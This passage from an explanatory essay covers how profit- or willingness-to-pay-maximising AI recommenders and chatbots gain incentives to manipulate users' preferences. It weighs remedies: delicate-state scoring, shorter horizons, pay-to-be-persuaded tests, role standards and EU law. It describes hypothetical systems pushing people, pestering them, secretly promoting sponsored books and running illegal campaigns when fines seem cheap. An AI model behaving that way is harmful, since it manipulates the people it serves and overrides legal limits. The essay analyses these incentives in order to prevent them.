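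Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but someone is standing on the short route next to a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the robot takes the long route, because it gets no credit for clearing the path. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route.

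The last part of the example shows an advantage over scoring by initial tastes. If Nadia's friends get her interested in cycling, the system can respond to her new enthusiasm, but it can't gain by producing that enthusiasm itself.

The researchers tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues used, where selection between recommenders had rewarded changes in readers' interests. They changed the selection score so that it no longer gave credit for those changes. Readers' interests then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. The online shop with 20 shopping assistants could do something similar by comparing the assistants on what customers would have bought with their original tastes.

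The remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried was moving recommenders between groups of readers. These moves slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. They made the recommendations more accurate, and readers in this simulation became more interested in whatever they saw.

For the same reason, readers' interests still drifted under the new method, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate thing is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influence from many directions. This argument would be weaker if most people got their information from one system.

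The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Experiments alone can't measure the score except for effects that take only one step, so the designer has to rely on a model of how people's tastes develop. The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate. If Nadia's beliefs count, the system gets no credit for truthfully telling her that the bicycle is easy to repair, but if they don't, it gets credit for lying about the repairs. The designer could count only false beliefs as delicate, but would then need a reliable way to identify them.

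The same method could remove the incentive to make the bus service worse. If the designer treats the service as delicate, worsening it doesn't raise the score, even if Nadia would really pay more as a result.

### Looking less far ahead

Shortening the horizon blocks slow campaigns but not quick ones. If a chatbot can make the £5 good attractive in ten minutes and then sell it, even a horizon of one conversation is long enough.

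This drawback may be smaller for a willingness-to-pay maximiser than for a system that counts clicks. The price Nadia would pay for a bicycle today already reflects the years of use she expects from it. But the system wouldn't be rewarded for benefits she doesn't foresee.

There may also be no single horizon below which a given kind of influence stops being worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues show that influence can be worthwhile over a short horizon, not over a medium one, and worthwhile again over a long one. Suppose pestering Nadia to join a cycling club brings in an extra £3 this month. She is then so annoyed that she spends £2 less in each of the next three months, but afterwards she enjoys the club and spends £1 more every month. Pestering her yields a net gain over one or two months and over eight or more, but not in between. Shortening the horizon from six months to two would therefore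 give the AI an incentive to pester her that it didn't have before.

### Would people pay to be persuaded?

None of the methods so far can distinguish the music course from a con if the sums of money are the same. Quiggin asks whether people would pay to see adverts, which suggests a way to do it. Before any persuasion, the designer could tell people what it would do to them and ask what they would pay for the persuasion and the product together.

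Someone who would like to enjoy string quartets might pay £3 in advance for a course and a recording that together cost £1 to provide. The score would rise by £2, even though the recording alone is worth nothing to them yet. But someone who heard an honest description of a con would want to be paid to go through with it.

The test also distinguishes between the two trainer adverts, which a level score treated alike. People who understood the adverts' effects would pay up to £5 to see the glamorous one and up to £5 to avoid the embarrassing one.

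People pay for lessons, and many pay for streaming without adverts, though those subscriptions often include other benefits. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a survey in which 18% of respondents opposed attempts to influence users, the most disliked behaviour the survey asked about or recorded. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. But a general dislike of influence doesn't show what anyone would pay to avoid a particular message.

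*Post-AGI Economies* uses the term "manipulation externality" for a change in someone's preferences that another agent strategically causes without paying for it or compensating them. Making the agent pay afterwards wouldn't solve this, because the persuasion has already changed the tastes that determine how much compensation the person wants, and someone who has been won over might ask for nothing.

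The designer also has to decide whether people start with a right to be left alone. If they do, the relevant figure is their willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment they would take to put up with persuasion. Without that right, a system could pester people and then count what they would pay to make it stop as a benefit it provides.

Wealth would still distort the results. A poor person might accept £5 to sit through a campaign, while a rich person would want £50. If the system gained £20 from each person who sat through it, it would target only the poor person. The test would also miss some good influence, because some people who would benefit from a music course won't pay for it if they can't imagine enjoying the music.

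### Standards instead of a score

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating preferences as the basic target. They say that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single number can't always represent values that people find hard to compare. It is also unclear what satisfying someone's preferences means once those preferences change.

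"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. A general-purpose assistant would try to do what a good assistant does, which isn't always what would most satisfy its user. Different systems could follow different standards, so people wouldn't need to agree on one measure of value for all of them.

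For a shopping assistant, the standards might include telling customers about cheaper equivalents, not exploiting their worries, and not making the product they came for sound dull. An assistant following the first standard would tell someone buying Bayer aspirin about the shop's own brand. Hanson's pledge for economists is another such standard.

This approach can rule out any tactic that the standards mention, including making people's alternatives worse and targeting people by wealth. But the developer would lose the convenience of a single number, and would have to settle disputes about what good advice is. For example, a company that sells bicycles will probably want looser standards than its customers do.

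Tan and colleagues accept that learned reward functions can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A developer could therefore use willingness to pay to choose a delivery route, and rely on standards to limit how the system talks to customers.

Even with standards, the system may learn to persuade reviewers if the developer rewards it whenever they think it has complied. Reviewers who check prices and product details themselves would be harder to fool than customers who rate the conversation.

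### Limits set by law

Governments can also forbid some means of persuasion, whatever score a system has. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. To show that a system breaks this rule, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
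3. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The preamble to the Act says that the company need not have intended the harm, and that harm can build up over time. It also says that lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

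A campaign that makes cycling look enviable would almost certainly be legal under this rule. The chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored books might meet the first three conditions, but getting a slightly less suitable e-book is unlikely to count as significant harm. A system that deceived people into gambling away their savings would be much more likely to break the rule. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but again only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

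Consumer law has a lower threshold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already forbids misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to make people buy things they otherwise wouldn't, even if it causes no significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would forbid traders from designing online interfaces in ways that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar rule already exists for online platforms, but it has large exceptions.

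The proposal also lists designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to the list. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after coming into force. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on personalised advertising leaves it out. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that further study is needed on whether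 the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents.

Rules like these are better suited to false claims and deceptive interfaces than to a year of friendly conversation that slowly makes Nadia keener on cycling. Each conversation might be honest and harmless, so a regulator would struggle to identify one that broke the law.

A fine may also fail to deter a maximiser that treats it as an ordinary cost. Suppose an illegal campaign would add £10 million to the score of a system whose owner has a turnover of £1 billion. A fine of 6% of turnover would be £60 million, but if the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected fine is only £6 million, so the system would run the campaign. If the developer left fines out of the score, the system would run the campaign even if it were certain to get caught. To prevent this, the developer has to rule out illegal campaigns before the system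 compares scores.
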